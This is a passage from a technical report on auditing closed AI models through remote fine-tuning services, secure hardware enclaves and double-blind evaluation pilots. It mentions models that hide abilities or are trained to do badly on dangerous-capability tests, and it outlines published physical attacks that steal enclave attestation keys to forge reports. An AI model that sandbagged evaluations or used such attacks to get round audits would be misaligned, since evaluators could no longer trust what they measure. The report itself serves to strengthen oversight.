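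Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which white-box attacks revealed dangerous abilities that ordinary prompting had missed, but those studies used open models. Input gradients also leak more about the weights than outputs do. To avoid sharing gradients, a developer could run the search for an attack prompt on its own servers and return only the finished prompt, just as a server can train a probe and return only its score.

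### Low-rank adapters

A fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.3 70B in which every weight has changed takes up another 140 gigabytes, and the developer needs a separate group of processors to run it. Most remote services avoid this with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the tuned model uses

W′ = W + BA

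If W is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, A has r rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and r columns, where r is the adapter's *rank*. With r = 32, A and B together hold 524,288 numbers, compared with 67 million in W. One such adapter in each of 80 layers would take up 84 megabytes. Real services usually adapt several matrices in each layer, but the total is still tiny compared with the model.

B normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Each training step then corrects only A and B:

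A ← A − η · ∂L/∂A  B ← B − η · ∂L/∂B

The server needs W to calculate these gradients, but it never has to change W or send it anywhere. When the tuned model runs, the server computes Wx and adds B(Ax), so many auditors and customers can share one copy of the base model, each with their own adapter. An auditor who downloaded an adapter would learn how wide the model is and how training changed it, but could not run it without W.

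### Uploading data and receiving an endpoint

OpenAI's service is a typical example of a commercial *upload service*. It works as follows, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*:

1. The customer writes a file of example prompts with the answers the model should give. Ten is the minimum, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50.
2. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and a training method, and starts the job.
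3. OpenAI trains the model, saving a checkpoint after each pass through the file. It keeps the last three.
4. OpenAI tests the result in 13 categories, such as illicit advice, hate and self-harm. If too many answers in any category fail, it blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible.
5. If the model passes, the customer gets a name for it and can send it prompts like any other OpenAI model.

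The checkpoints are also models to query, and the customer never receives a file of weights.

Developers also offer *reinforcement fine-tuning*, in which the customer supplies prompts and a program that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the service makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits an auditor who can recognise a correct answer but doesn't want to write dangerous ones into a training file. But if the model is hiding an ability and never answers correctly, every score is the same and there is nothing to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning on a few examples first would get the training started, and Google's service lets customers run reinforcement fine-tuning on a model they have already fine-tuned this way.

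### Controlling the training loop

Tinker, a service from the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives the user much more control. The user's own computer runs the training program and calls Tinker's servers for the heavy arithmetic. In outline, the program looks like this:

```python
trainer = service_client.create_lora_training_client(
    base_model="Qwen/Qwen3-8B", rank=32)
for batch in batches:
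    trainer.forward_backward(batch, "cross_entropy")
    trainer.optim_step(types.AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))
tuned = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client()
```

The first call attaches a new adapter to the chosen model. `forward_backward` runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the loss (here, how low a probability the model gave the correct tokens) and calculates the gradients. `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the adapter. The last line saves the result and returns a way to send prompts to it. An auditor can do this after every step and plot test scores against training. A score that jumps after two steps suggests the model had a hidden ability, while a slow climb over thousands of steps looks more like learning.

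The auditor can also write their own loss function. According to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, that function receives the log-probability that the model gave each token, and currently cannot use anything else from the model. By the chain rule, the gradient that the server needs splits into two parts:

∂L/∂A = Σₜ (∂L/∂ℓₜ) · (∂ℓₜ/∂A)

Here ℓₜ is the log-probability of token t. The auditor's computer can calculate the left-hand factor, which is one number per token, and the server can calculate the right-hand factor, which requires the weights. An auditor could, for example, reward the model for preferring a full answer to a refusal, even if the developer had not added support for that objective. An interface like this could therefore provide one part of AL3 without exposing activations. It would not support the prompt search described above, because Tinker's documented calls do not include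 gradients with respect to the input.

| | Upload service | Training-loop service |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor controls | The examples or the scoring program, and a few settings | Every batch, the loss function, the size of each step and the adapter's rank |
| What comes back | A model to query, recent checkpoints, and the result of the safety check | The loss and token log-probabilities at each step, answers at any point, saved states and the adapter |
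| What stays hidden | The weights and much of the training procedure | On a closed model, the weights |

### Which closed models are available

In December 2026, outsiders can fine-tune some closed models through upload services, but not the strongest ones, and OpenAI is reducing access. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May. On 2 July OpenAI also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start new jobs. Supervised fine-tuning covers only the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only on o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, also listed GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family for fine-tuning in May.

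Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, that customers can train with their own scoring programs. Google trains an adapter and puts the tuned model on an endpoint, which costs 1.5 times as much to query as the base model. The service is still in preview.

Amazon Nova Forge, an AWS service, offers the widest range of checkpoints. Approved customers can start from checkpoints saved at every phase of the Nova models' training, including early ones. An auditor could use these to find out when an ability appeared, and whether later training removed it or only taught the model not to show it. Customers can also run scoring programs in their own environment.

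No closed model seems to be available through a training-loop service. Tinker hosts only open-weight models, with one billion to more than a trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. But its design doesn't require the base weights to be public, so a developer could offer the same kind of interface to a closed model.

### Audits that used fine-tuning access

Published cases of a developer giving an outside auditor fine-tuning access to a closed frontier model are hard to find. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports, and they cite a 2023 OpenAI document as precedent for supervised fine-tuning on custom data, but they don't describe an audit that used it. Some auditors may have had such access under unpublished agreements.

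The nearest documented case involves an open-weight model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI trained it adversarially to test whether a malicious user could push its abilities past the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework. METR (2025) reviewed the method but did not do the training. It made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and internal safety advisory group. The review was narrow, since a recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The case is still a useful example for closed systems, because an auditor can criticise a weak attempt at fine-tuning without access to the weights.

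Under the 2026 arrangements at OpenAI, METR can run "elicitation experiments" on checkpoints from a training run, and Apollo Research gets computing power for its own tests. Either could include fine-tuning, but the published terms don't mention it. Apollo Research has studied the effects of training before, when it stress-tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming, but the training interventions were OpenAI's.

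### Obstacles and possible answers

The safety check in step 4 of OpenAI's procedure makes its upload service nearly useless for testing dangerous abilities, because it is meant to block models trained to do things like answer questions about weapons. An auditor whose model is blocked learns that the training overcame the safeguards, but can't measure the model's dangerous ability. The developer could exempt approved auditors from the check. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) proposed research interfaces with looser fine-tuning rules for trusted auditors, and Amazon already does something similar. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), approved customers can adjust moderation in four areas, including safety and security, while the controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed. Amazon grants this for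 business purposes, however, and a test of weapons knowledge would need a much larger exemption.

When fine-tuning through an upload service fails to change anything, an auditor who doesn't know the training settings can't tell why. The model may lack the ability, or the service may have used too small an adapter, taken too few steps or dropped some of the auditor's examples. OpenAI's guide does not mention the size or type of adapter, or whether the service uses one at all. A developer could solve most of this by giving the auditor a record of the run with the adapter's rank, the layers it covered, the learning rate, the loss after each step and the number of rejected examples. This record would reveal little about the weights. A training-loop service would make most of it unnecessary, since the auditor would choose the settings.

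Even with full disclosure, an adapter may be too weak to support a negative finding. However long the training lasts, BAx is a combination of the r columns of B, so a rank-8 adapter can push a matrix's output in only eight directions. *About supervised fine tuning for Gemini models*, a third-party copy of Google's documentation, lists 8 as the largest adapter size. Thinking Machines, which sells a LoRA service, believes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for many important uses, but those may not include uncovering an ability that a model has learned to hide. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality.

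The best answer is probably a control test, in which the developer trains a copy of the same model to hide a known ability behind a password and gives the auditor access to it without the password. If the auditor's adapter brings the ability back, a failure to bring out an ability in the real model is stronger evidence that the ability is absent. If the adapter fails on the control, the auditor knows the tool is too weak and can ask for a higher rank, or ask the developer to run full fine-tuning under the auditor's instructions. Taylor and colleagues' warning about password locks applies here too, so a negative result is still weaker evidence than a positive one.

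The last problem is that a successful test leaves a model with strong abilities and no refusals on the developer's servers, where anyone who got hold of the auditor's login could use it. Charnock and colleagues also worry that the training data and the methods for bypassing safeguards could leak. Tinker lets users set a saved checkpoint to expire after a chosen number of seconds, but by default checkpoints never expire. Users can also load a checkpoint from another person's account with an access token, and can download the finished adapter. A service for closed models would have to block this sharing and downloading, and could also make expiry compulsory and tie each adapter to named auditors. It should also keep the raw gradients on the server, because the auditor can train without seeing them.

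The developer would probably want to log every prompt sent to such a variant, including the auditor's test questions. Training on different questions, as in the biology example, at least keeps the secret test out of the training file.

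## Secure enclaves: how they work, what they cost and how they fail

In every remote service described so far, the developer can read the auditor's prompts. With a secure enclave, a developer could host a test without seeing the questions, and an auditor or a cloud company could host a model without seeing the weights.

*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes two main designs for secure enclaves. The older one, best known from Intel's SGX, protects part of a single program. The newer one protects a whole *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. AI work uses the newer design because Nvidia's confidential GPUs require a protected virtual machine.

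### From a key in the chip to a test score

Suppose the developer and the auditor from the biology example agree to run the 400 secret questions in an enclave. Both have read the scoring program, and both accept that only the score will leave the machine.

1. The processor holds a secret key that the manufacturer put into the chip and that no software can read. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the key's signatures.
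2. The host, meaning whoever runs the server, starts a protected virtual machine. The processor creates a new encryption key for it and scrambles everything it writes to the memory chips. The data is readable only inside the processor.
3. As the host loads the first layer of software, the processor computes its hash. That layer hashes the next one before starting it, and so on through the operating system to the scoring program.
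4. The software in the enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor puts the public key, the hashes and its own model and firmware version into an attestation report and signs it.
5. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, the firmware must be up to date, and the hashes must match those of the agreed software.
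6. If everything matches, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights, and the auditor sends the questions. Both encrypt their messages with the public key from the report, so that only this enclave can read them.
7. The enclave runs the model, counts the correct answers and releases the score.

The hashes in step 3 can form a chain, in which each new value depends on all the earlier ones:

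mₙ = H(mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(layerₙ))

H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two values end to end, and mₙ is the measurement after n layers. If the host changes one character of the operating system, every later measurement changes, and the final one no longer matches the expected value.

The public key in the report matters as much as the hashes. Without it, the host could collect a genuine report from an enclave, show it to both sides, and receive the weights and questions on an ordinary computer.

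In the terms of structured transparency, an enclave gives both sides input privacy. It also gives them output verification, because they know which program produced the score. It provides most of flow governance, since nobody can alter the program without changing its hash, though the host can still switch off the machine at any time. Output privacy depends on the scoring program, because an enclave will run even a program that prints the weights. For input verification, the program can hash the weights file it receives and publish the hash next to the score.

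### What both sides still have to trust

A system's *trusted computing base* is everything that could break its security if it contained a flaw. An ordinary server's base includes the host's operating system and the people who administer it. An enclave removes both from the base, leaving the processor and its firmware, which the manufacturer supplies, and the software inside the virtual machine.

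In practice, users rarely supply all of the second part themselves. Cloud companies usually insert the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and ANSSI found that no cloud offering for protected virtual machines let users check the full chain of software. A dishonest administrator could add code in a part that users can't check. Users can check the full chain on physical servers that they control completely, but this takes expert work.

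A matching hash also shows only that the expected software is running, and that software may still contain a backdoor. To rule one out, someone has to read the source code and check that the running program was compiled from it. *Reproducible builds* make the second step possible. Compilers normally add details such as the time of compilation, so two people who compile the same code get slightly different files with unrelated hashes. A reproducible build removes those differences, so the auditor can compile the published source and compare the hash of the result with the one in the attestation report.

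Manufacturers vary in how much of their software outsiders can check. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), Intel publishes the source of its TDX modules with full documentation and reproducible builds, while AMD's published firmware lacked even basic documentation. Chips are harder to check than software. Inspectors can take random samples apart, but they have no practical way to show that a particular processor matches its published design.

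In an AI audit, the developer will want to keep its inference code secret, even from the auditor. One solution would be to run that code in an inner compartment with no outside connection, while a small open program passes questions in and the score out. The auditor could then check the open program line by line and would not need to trust the secret code to keep the questions private. The secret code could still be written to recognise the questions and give weak answers, so the auditor would also need some assurance that customers' requests run on the same code.

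### Adding a GPU

Large models run on GPUs, but until recently the protected area did not reach beyond the main processor. Nvidia extended it to the GPU with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how this works from the traffic between Nvidia's software and an H100.

The H100 has an identity key, which Nvidia burns into fuses on the chip during manufacture. When a protected virtual machine takes control of the GPU, the two negotiate a shared secret and derive keys from it. They use these keys to encrypt all later data that crosses the cable between processor and GPU, because the host could tap the cable. The GPU also produces a signed attestation report, so in step 5 both sides have two reports to check.

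The GPU holds the weights and activations unencrypted in its memory, and a firewall on the chip blocks outside requests for them. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, and Gu and colleagues note that trying to open the package and probe it would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia's security guarantees exclude such attacks.

Much of this is hard to check because Nvidia keeps most of the relevant firmware secret. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two security processors on the H100 produces the attestation report, because Nvidia has described it differently in its talks and its patents.

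When a model runs on several GPUs, the links between them also need protection. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs exchange data unencrypted, while its newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links. But on Blackwell's B300 servers, the host's software still controls how traffic is routed between the GPUs, and the virtual machine cannot yet include that software in its attestation.

### What ordinary model serving costs

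In tests from 2025 and 2026, running a model in an enclave reduced its speed by anywhere from about 1% to more than half. On an H100 GPU, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput, the number of tokens generated per second. The loss shrank as the GPU handled more and longer requests together. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 11.5–20.2% on a single H100 with two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests inside the enclave than outside it.

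The overhead of an enclave depends heavily on the software that serves the model. *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026) compared two widely used free programs, vLLM and SGLang, on machines with AMD and Intel enclaves. The overhead was 1–13% with vLLM and 3–66% with SGLang. These figures probably measure extra time rather than lost output, because another overhead figure in the study exceeds 150% and output can't fall by more than 100%. If so, the worst SGLang run took 1.66 times as long and produced about 40% fewer tokens per second. When requests arrived one after another and had to queue, the relative delay for each request was often twice as large.

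All four sets of Blackwell figures below come from companies that sell confidential computing. *The Serialized Bridge*, by Yin and Wang (2026) of Phala, reports losses of 13–27% with software that they had not yet adjusted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* is by Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* reports tests that Verma and Drean (2026) ran for Tinfoil, which serves all its models from enclaves. The fourth set is NVIDIA's own, from *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Mixture-of-experts models, which the table mentions, use only part of their weights for each token.

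| Vendor's test | Model and setting | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | GPT-OSS-120B on a B300, light traffic | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B on a B300, vLLM's default settings | 13.0–14.2% |
| Yin and Wang | Two mixture-of-experts models on a B300, vLLM's default settings | 24.7–27.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving on B200s, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving on B200s, well-configured software | 1–3% |
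| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, vLLM without adjustments | 30–48% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server, SGLang with Nvidia's improvements | 1–7.5% |

The delay comes from traffic between the processor and the GPU. The GPU's arithmetic is barely affected. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 and got 99.8% of the normal speed. Normally a GPU fetches data directly from the processor's memory, but it cannot read an enclave's encrypted memory. The processor therefore has to re-encrypt each piece of data and copy it to a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it. Results return the same way.

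Each crossing has a fixed setup cost, however small the piece of data, and pieces that would normally travel side by side have to queue. Yin and Wang traced the effect in a run of Qwen3.6-27B with 128 simultaneous requests. At every step, vLLM sent six small pieces of data to the GPU, and each took about 1.36 milliseconds longer than it would have outside an enclave:

6 × 1.36 ms ≈ 8.2 ms

The time per step rose by 8.7 milliseconds, from 21.5 to 30.2, so those six pieces account for nearly all of the increase. Heavier workloads often lose less performance because the setup time stays the same while the GPU does more between crossings. A faster GPU loses a larger share of its performance. The same software and workload lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300.

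Software that makes fewer crossings, or does not wait for them, recovers much of the loss. By changing one vLLM setting, Yin and Wang reduced the loss for Qwen3.6-27B from 21% to 9%. Nvidia rewrote part of SGLang so that the main program no longer waits for each token to return from the GPU, which probably explains why SGLang does well in Nvidia's test and badly in Park and Thans's. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once, on hardware they had for a limited time, so small differences in their results are unreliable.

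Fine-tuning costs more than well-configured serving. Verma and Drean trained Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s and lost 21% of throughput when they updated all the weights and 30% when they trained only a low-rank adapter. The adapter requires less arithmetic per step but almost as many crossings. (Tools for reading activations have their own overhead, which the test with GLM-5.1 measured.)

An auditor should budget using the higher figures, because the lowest ones come from vendors that had tuned the software. With a 27% loss of speed, a 10-hour test would take 10 ÷ 0.73, or 13.7 hours. That delay may bother a company serving millions of customers, but it hardly matters in a week-long audit.

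### Attacks by whoever can touch the machine

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated enclaves using cheap equipment attached to a server's memory. All three require physical access to the server.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. The hardware cost less than 50 euros and worked on servers from both Intel and AMD, according to KU Leuven. On Intel's SGX, the team could read and change protected data and extract a key the processor uses for attestation (conference abstract, reposted by cysecstream, 2026). On up-to-date AMD systems, they bypassed attestation completely.

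Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University obtained the attestation key of an SGX server with an attack called WireTap. The second-hand equipment cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

Both attacks worked only on an older type of memory, DDR4. In October the WireTap group extended its work to the newer DDR5 with TEE.fail, also for under $1,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate of $170,000 for such equipment. The researchers extracted Intel attestation keys from a machine that passed Intel's checks as fully trusted and up to date. On AMD's newest design, they took signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran GPU programs without protection while still passing the checks. One of the defeated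 systems came from Phala, which employs Yin and Wang. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must also control the server's operating system, which a host does anyway.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single leaked file. The thief can use it to sign a report for an ordinary computer, and both sides would accept that report in step 5. Both sides would then send the questions and the key to the weights to a machine that protects neither. The thief does not need to touch the audit machine, because a key from any genuine processor of the right kind will work.

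Manufacturers mostly replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) still treats such attacks as out of scope, and according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Neither AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) nor its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits members of the Battering RAM team, announces a fix. AMD does sometimes go further than it has promised. In December 2025 it released updates for a different flaw that also required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

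In 2026, researchers described a software-only attack called Fabricked that could let a dishonest host read the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD does promise protection against this kind of attack, since its design assumes that the host's firmware may be hostile.

On 1 October 2025, before TEE.fail was published, ANSSI concluded that confidential computing is not secure enough against "a hostile administrator performing targeted, active attacks", and that users should not rely on it if they distrust the company hosting their data. Attackers had regularly bypassed these protections in the ten years since they appeared, and no enclave that supports remote attestation had a formal security certification. ANSSI still recommends protected virtual machines as an extra layer of defence, because they make some attacks harder,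 such as those from other customers on the same server. For sensitive data, it advises using a trusted host or dedicated machines in a controlled building.

### Who should host the machine

ANSSI wrote for cloud customers, but an audit is close to the case it warns about. The auditor and the developer use an enclave because they do not fully trust each other, and if either hosts the machine, a party with a stake in the audit has physical access to it.

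| Host | What the host could gain by attacking | Damage | Extra protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The auditor's questions, or a faked result | The auditor has to write a new test, and may not know it | The auditor inspects the server and keeps watch during the run |
| Auditor | The weights | The developer loses its most valuable file for good | The developer would have to guard the auditor's premises |
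| Third party | Both secrets | Depends on whom the host tells | A host with nothing to gain, and a locked, monitored room |

Leaking the weights would be worse than leaking the auditor's questions, because nobody can recall the weights. The auditor can replace the questions, though a good test of dangerous biology may take months to write. Few developers would therefore let an auditor host the model, even a careful and honest one, since a burglar or a dishonest employee could attack the machine. The auditor would also need to buy or rent servers large enough for the model.

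Developers will probably prefer to host the machine themselves, because the weights then never leave. In that case the enclave protects only the auditor, against a developer that owns the building. KU Leuven's researchers warn that an attack like theirs leaves no trace, so the auditor could not discover it afterwards. The auditor's staff could examine the server before the test, seal it and stay with it until the test ends. This would be fairly easy for auditors who already work on the developer's premises. The staff could also record the processor's unique number and accept attestation reports only from that chip. Chuang and colleagues describe this kind of list, and checks on a machine's location, as the main responses to their attack. A list stops the developer from using a key stolen from another processor, but only guarding the server can protect the key in the listed one.

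A third party would in principle be the fairest host, because it has no stake in the score. The obvious candidates are the big cloud companies, but they also develop or sell AI models, some of their staff can reach the servers, and their standard services have the attestation gaps that ANSSI found. A government laboratory or a specialised data centre could offer dedicated servers, and representatives of the developer and the auditor could watch the installation. The developer would still have to let an encrypted copy of its weights leave its own systems, and both sides would have to trust the guards.

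An enclave makes it harder for the host to cheat. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read the questions in a log file, perhaps by accident. With an enclave, the administrator has to know of a software flaw, or plan an attack, obtain equipment and tamper with a machine in a guarded room. This protects better against careless logging and casual curiosity, and may be enough for many audits, but on its own it is a weak defence against a company or government that badly wants the other side's secret. The pilots described in the next section have tried enclaves with real developers and auditors.

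### FlexHEG

Better hardware could reduce the need for guards. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a design called FlexHEG, which seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with all its memory and a second chip, the *guarantee processor*. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work.

The guarantee processor would have access to everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It could encrypt the data, sign statements about what the chip had run, and enforce rules, such as allowing the weights to leave only in encrypted form. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. This protection would address the weakness behind the 2025 attacks, in which anyone with access to the server could reach the memory modules on its circuit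 board.

Petrie and colleagues list private evaluations among the uses of secure hardware. Two countries could show each other that a model scores below some level on a dangerous-capability test without revealing the model or its answers. They want the design to be open to inspection and able to withstand attacks by governments, which is far more than today's manufacturers promise. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Both sides would also need to trust the factories that make the parts. Petrie and colleagues also note that a verified score means little if the developer has trained the model to do badly on the test, and they doubt that the hardware could easily rule this out without exposing private details of the training.

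## Double-blind evaluations: from GPT-2 in 2024 to Gemini in 2026

In a double-blind evaluation, the auditor cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test questions. This has been piloted twice inside secure enclaves, both times with OpenMined's PySyft software. The 2024 pilot used public material in place of real secrets, while the 2026 pilot used a closed Google model and unpublished questions.

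In their 2026 report on the Google pilot, Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. If the questions stay secret, the auditor can use them again on next year's model and compare the scores. But secrecy doesn't stop selective reporting. They also mention a company that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published the best result.

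### GPT-2 and five rows of biology

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt et al., 2024) describes a test that OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). OpenMined wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a joint calculation and then enforce that agreement. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's closed models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential tests, so a leak would have harmed nobody.

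Each organisation ran its own PySyft server, which held its real asset and a mock version. The calculation ran on a third machine, an enclave in Microsoft's Azure cloud with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Staff had to change firewall settings to connect the three machines, and both organisations had to approve the connection.

A researcher at either organisation could then write an evaluation program using the mock model and mock questions. The researcher submitted it with rules about its inputs, outputs and the conditions for running it. Staff on both sides read and signed the program. The weights and questions went to the enclave over an encrypted channel, the researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down.

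The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the model and questions into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the other 27 minutes working out and approving the program.

Beers and Toner wrote in 2025 that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. They cite the 2024 report, which doesn't contain that figure. "Under two hours" is consistent with the 2024 figure of 71 seconds, but it is so loose that it could mislead readers about the enclave's speed. The 2024 figures are better evidence because they are exact and come from the people who ran the pilot.

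Neither figure includes the time needed to set up the servers or get permission to take part. Trask and colleagues planned to judge the pilot partly by how long each organisation took to get its internal approvals, which may well have been the most time-consuming step, but they did not publish that number.

Reviewing a program takes about as long whether it has five questions or 5,000, so half an hour matters little for a fixed test that the auditor runs once. It matters more in an exploratory audit, where the auditor keeps changing the program after seeing the results. If each of twenty changes needed another 27-minute review, the reviews would take nine hours of joint calls. Small changes would take less time to review, but the code of a modern closed model would take far longer than GPT-2's.

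The participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which lets users see that a connection is secure without reading the certificates.

The pilot exposed two things that a real audit would need to hide, though this was harmless with GPT-2. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, according to Beers and Toner, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture.

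### Hidden code with allowed operations

Both sides trust the enclave because they have read the program that will run there. But if the developer hides its inference code, the auditor cannot tell whether that code copies the questions to the developer.

The 2026 report's solution relies on programs being made of functions that call smaller functions. At some level the functions are too basic to be secret. Much of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications and additions, which the free software libraries PyTorch and JAX provide as public functions. The developer's secret is which functions the model uses, in what order and with what settings.

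The developer can therefore hide the order and settings and promise to use only functions from an agreed *allow-list*. Adding two lists of numbers can go on the list, because it cannot send anything anywhere. Starting a network server cannot. If no function in the hidden part can send data out of the enclave, or put it where another program would send it out, then the hidden part cannot leak the questions. In outline, the auditor might see this:

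```python
def answer(prompt):
    h = embed(prompt)
    # hidden: 200 lines
    # calls only: matmul, add, softmax
    return choose_tokens(h)
```

A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden lines against the list. The check runs inside the enclave, so the auditor receives the result with an attestation and does not have to rely on the developer's word.

This check covers leaks, but it doesn't rule out hidden code that tampers with answers. Code that only multiplies and adds can still recognise a question about weapons and make the answer worse. The allow-list also can't rule out slower, subtler leaks. Hidden code could do extra multiplications whenever a question mentions a certain subject, and a host timing the machine from outside could notice the delay, though this would reveal only a little about each question. The 2024 report listed timing as a problem for future research, but it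 was concerned with the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster.

Auditors can hide parts of their scoring code in the same way, but the developer then needs a stricter rule. The auditor is supposed to receive the output, so hidden code that could read the weights could copy some of them into the results with ordinary arithmetic, even without a network connection. The developer can prevent this by giving the hidden code only the model's answers. That rule would also stop the auditor from hiding any code that reads activations.

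### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside auditors had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side seeing the other's secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the aim to an exam in which students don't see the questions in advance. AVERI, a nonprofit research institute for AI auditing, ran the first test, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, then ran its own.

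The procedure in the technical report goes like this:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, and the auditor gathers its questions and scoring code.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave. Whoever does this can switch the machine off, but gets no other special powers.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for an attestation report and check that it is running the expected software.
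4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its asset for the other to work with. They can skip this if the model uses a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its real asset and its code, with the secret parts of the code redacted.
6. Each side reads the other's redacted code, checks the attestation that the hidden parts use only allowed operations, and approves or refuses.
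7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it. The enclave then shuts down.

The pilot used one virtual machine in Confidential Space, Google's service for joint calculations in enclaves. The machine had an Intel processor with TDX and one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the weights into the enclave uncompressed, so anyone who reads the hardware list can guess that they take up less than 80 gigabytes. No enclave can protect this small trade secret, because people can infer it from the choice of machine.

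AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry body that develops tests for AI systems. It used a selection from a reserve that MLCommons keeps of prompts no model has ever processed. These prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote them had signed strict confidentiality agreements. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, which tried to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

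AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The technical report describes the method but omits the model's scores, the number of prompts and the running time, and it gives no evidence about whether Gemini is safe.

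The pilot still went well beyond the 2024 test because both sides put something valuable into the enclave. MLCommons risked part of a reserve that a leak would have made useless as a secret test, and Google risked the weights of a commercial product. MLCommons had used the technology before, to test encrypted medical-imaging models in Confidential Space. Google risked less than the phrase "frontier-class" suggests, since Flash-Lite was the smallest model in a family that newer Gemini models had already replaced.

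### Where the pilot fell short of the design

The technical report explains how a double-blind evaluation should work, but according to its discussion, the pilot departed from this in several ways.

| What the design requires | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Hidden code uses only operations from a public list | Some of Google's code used its own private operations, which AVERI could not inspect or check against a list |
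| Anyone can rebuild the enclave's software from its source and get the same hash | The source of the operating system is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the exact builds, because they need Google's private signing keys |
| Each side checks the attestation report itself | Google's services signed and verified the report |
| The system can hold the largest models | The model ran on one GPU |

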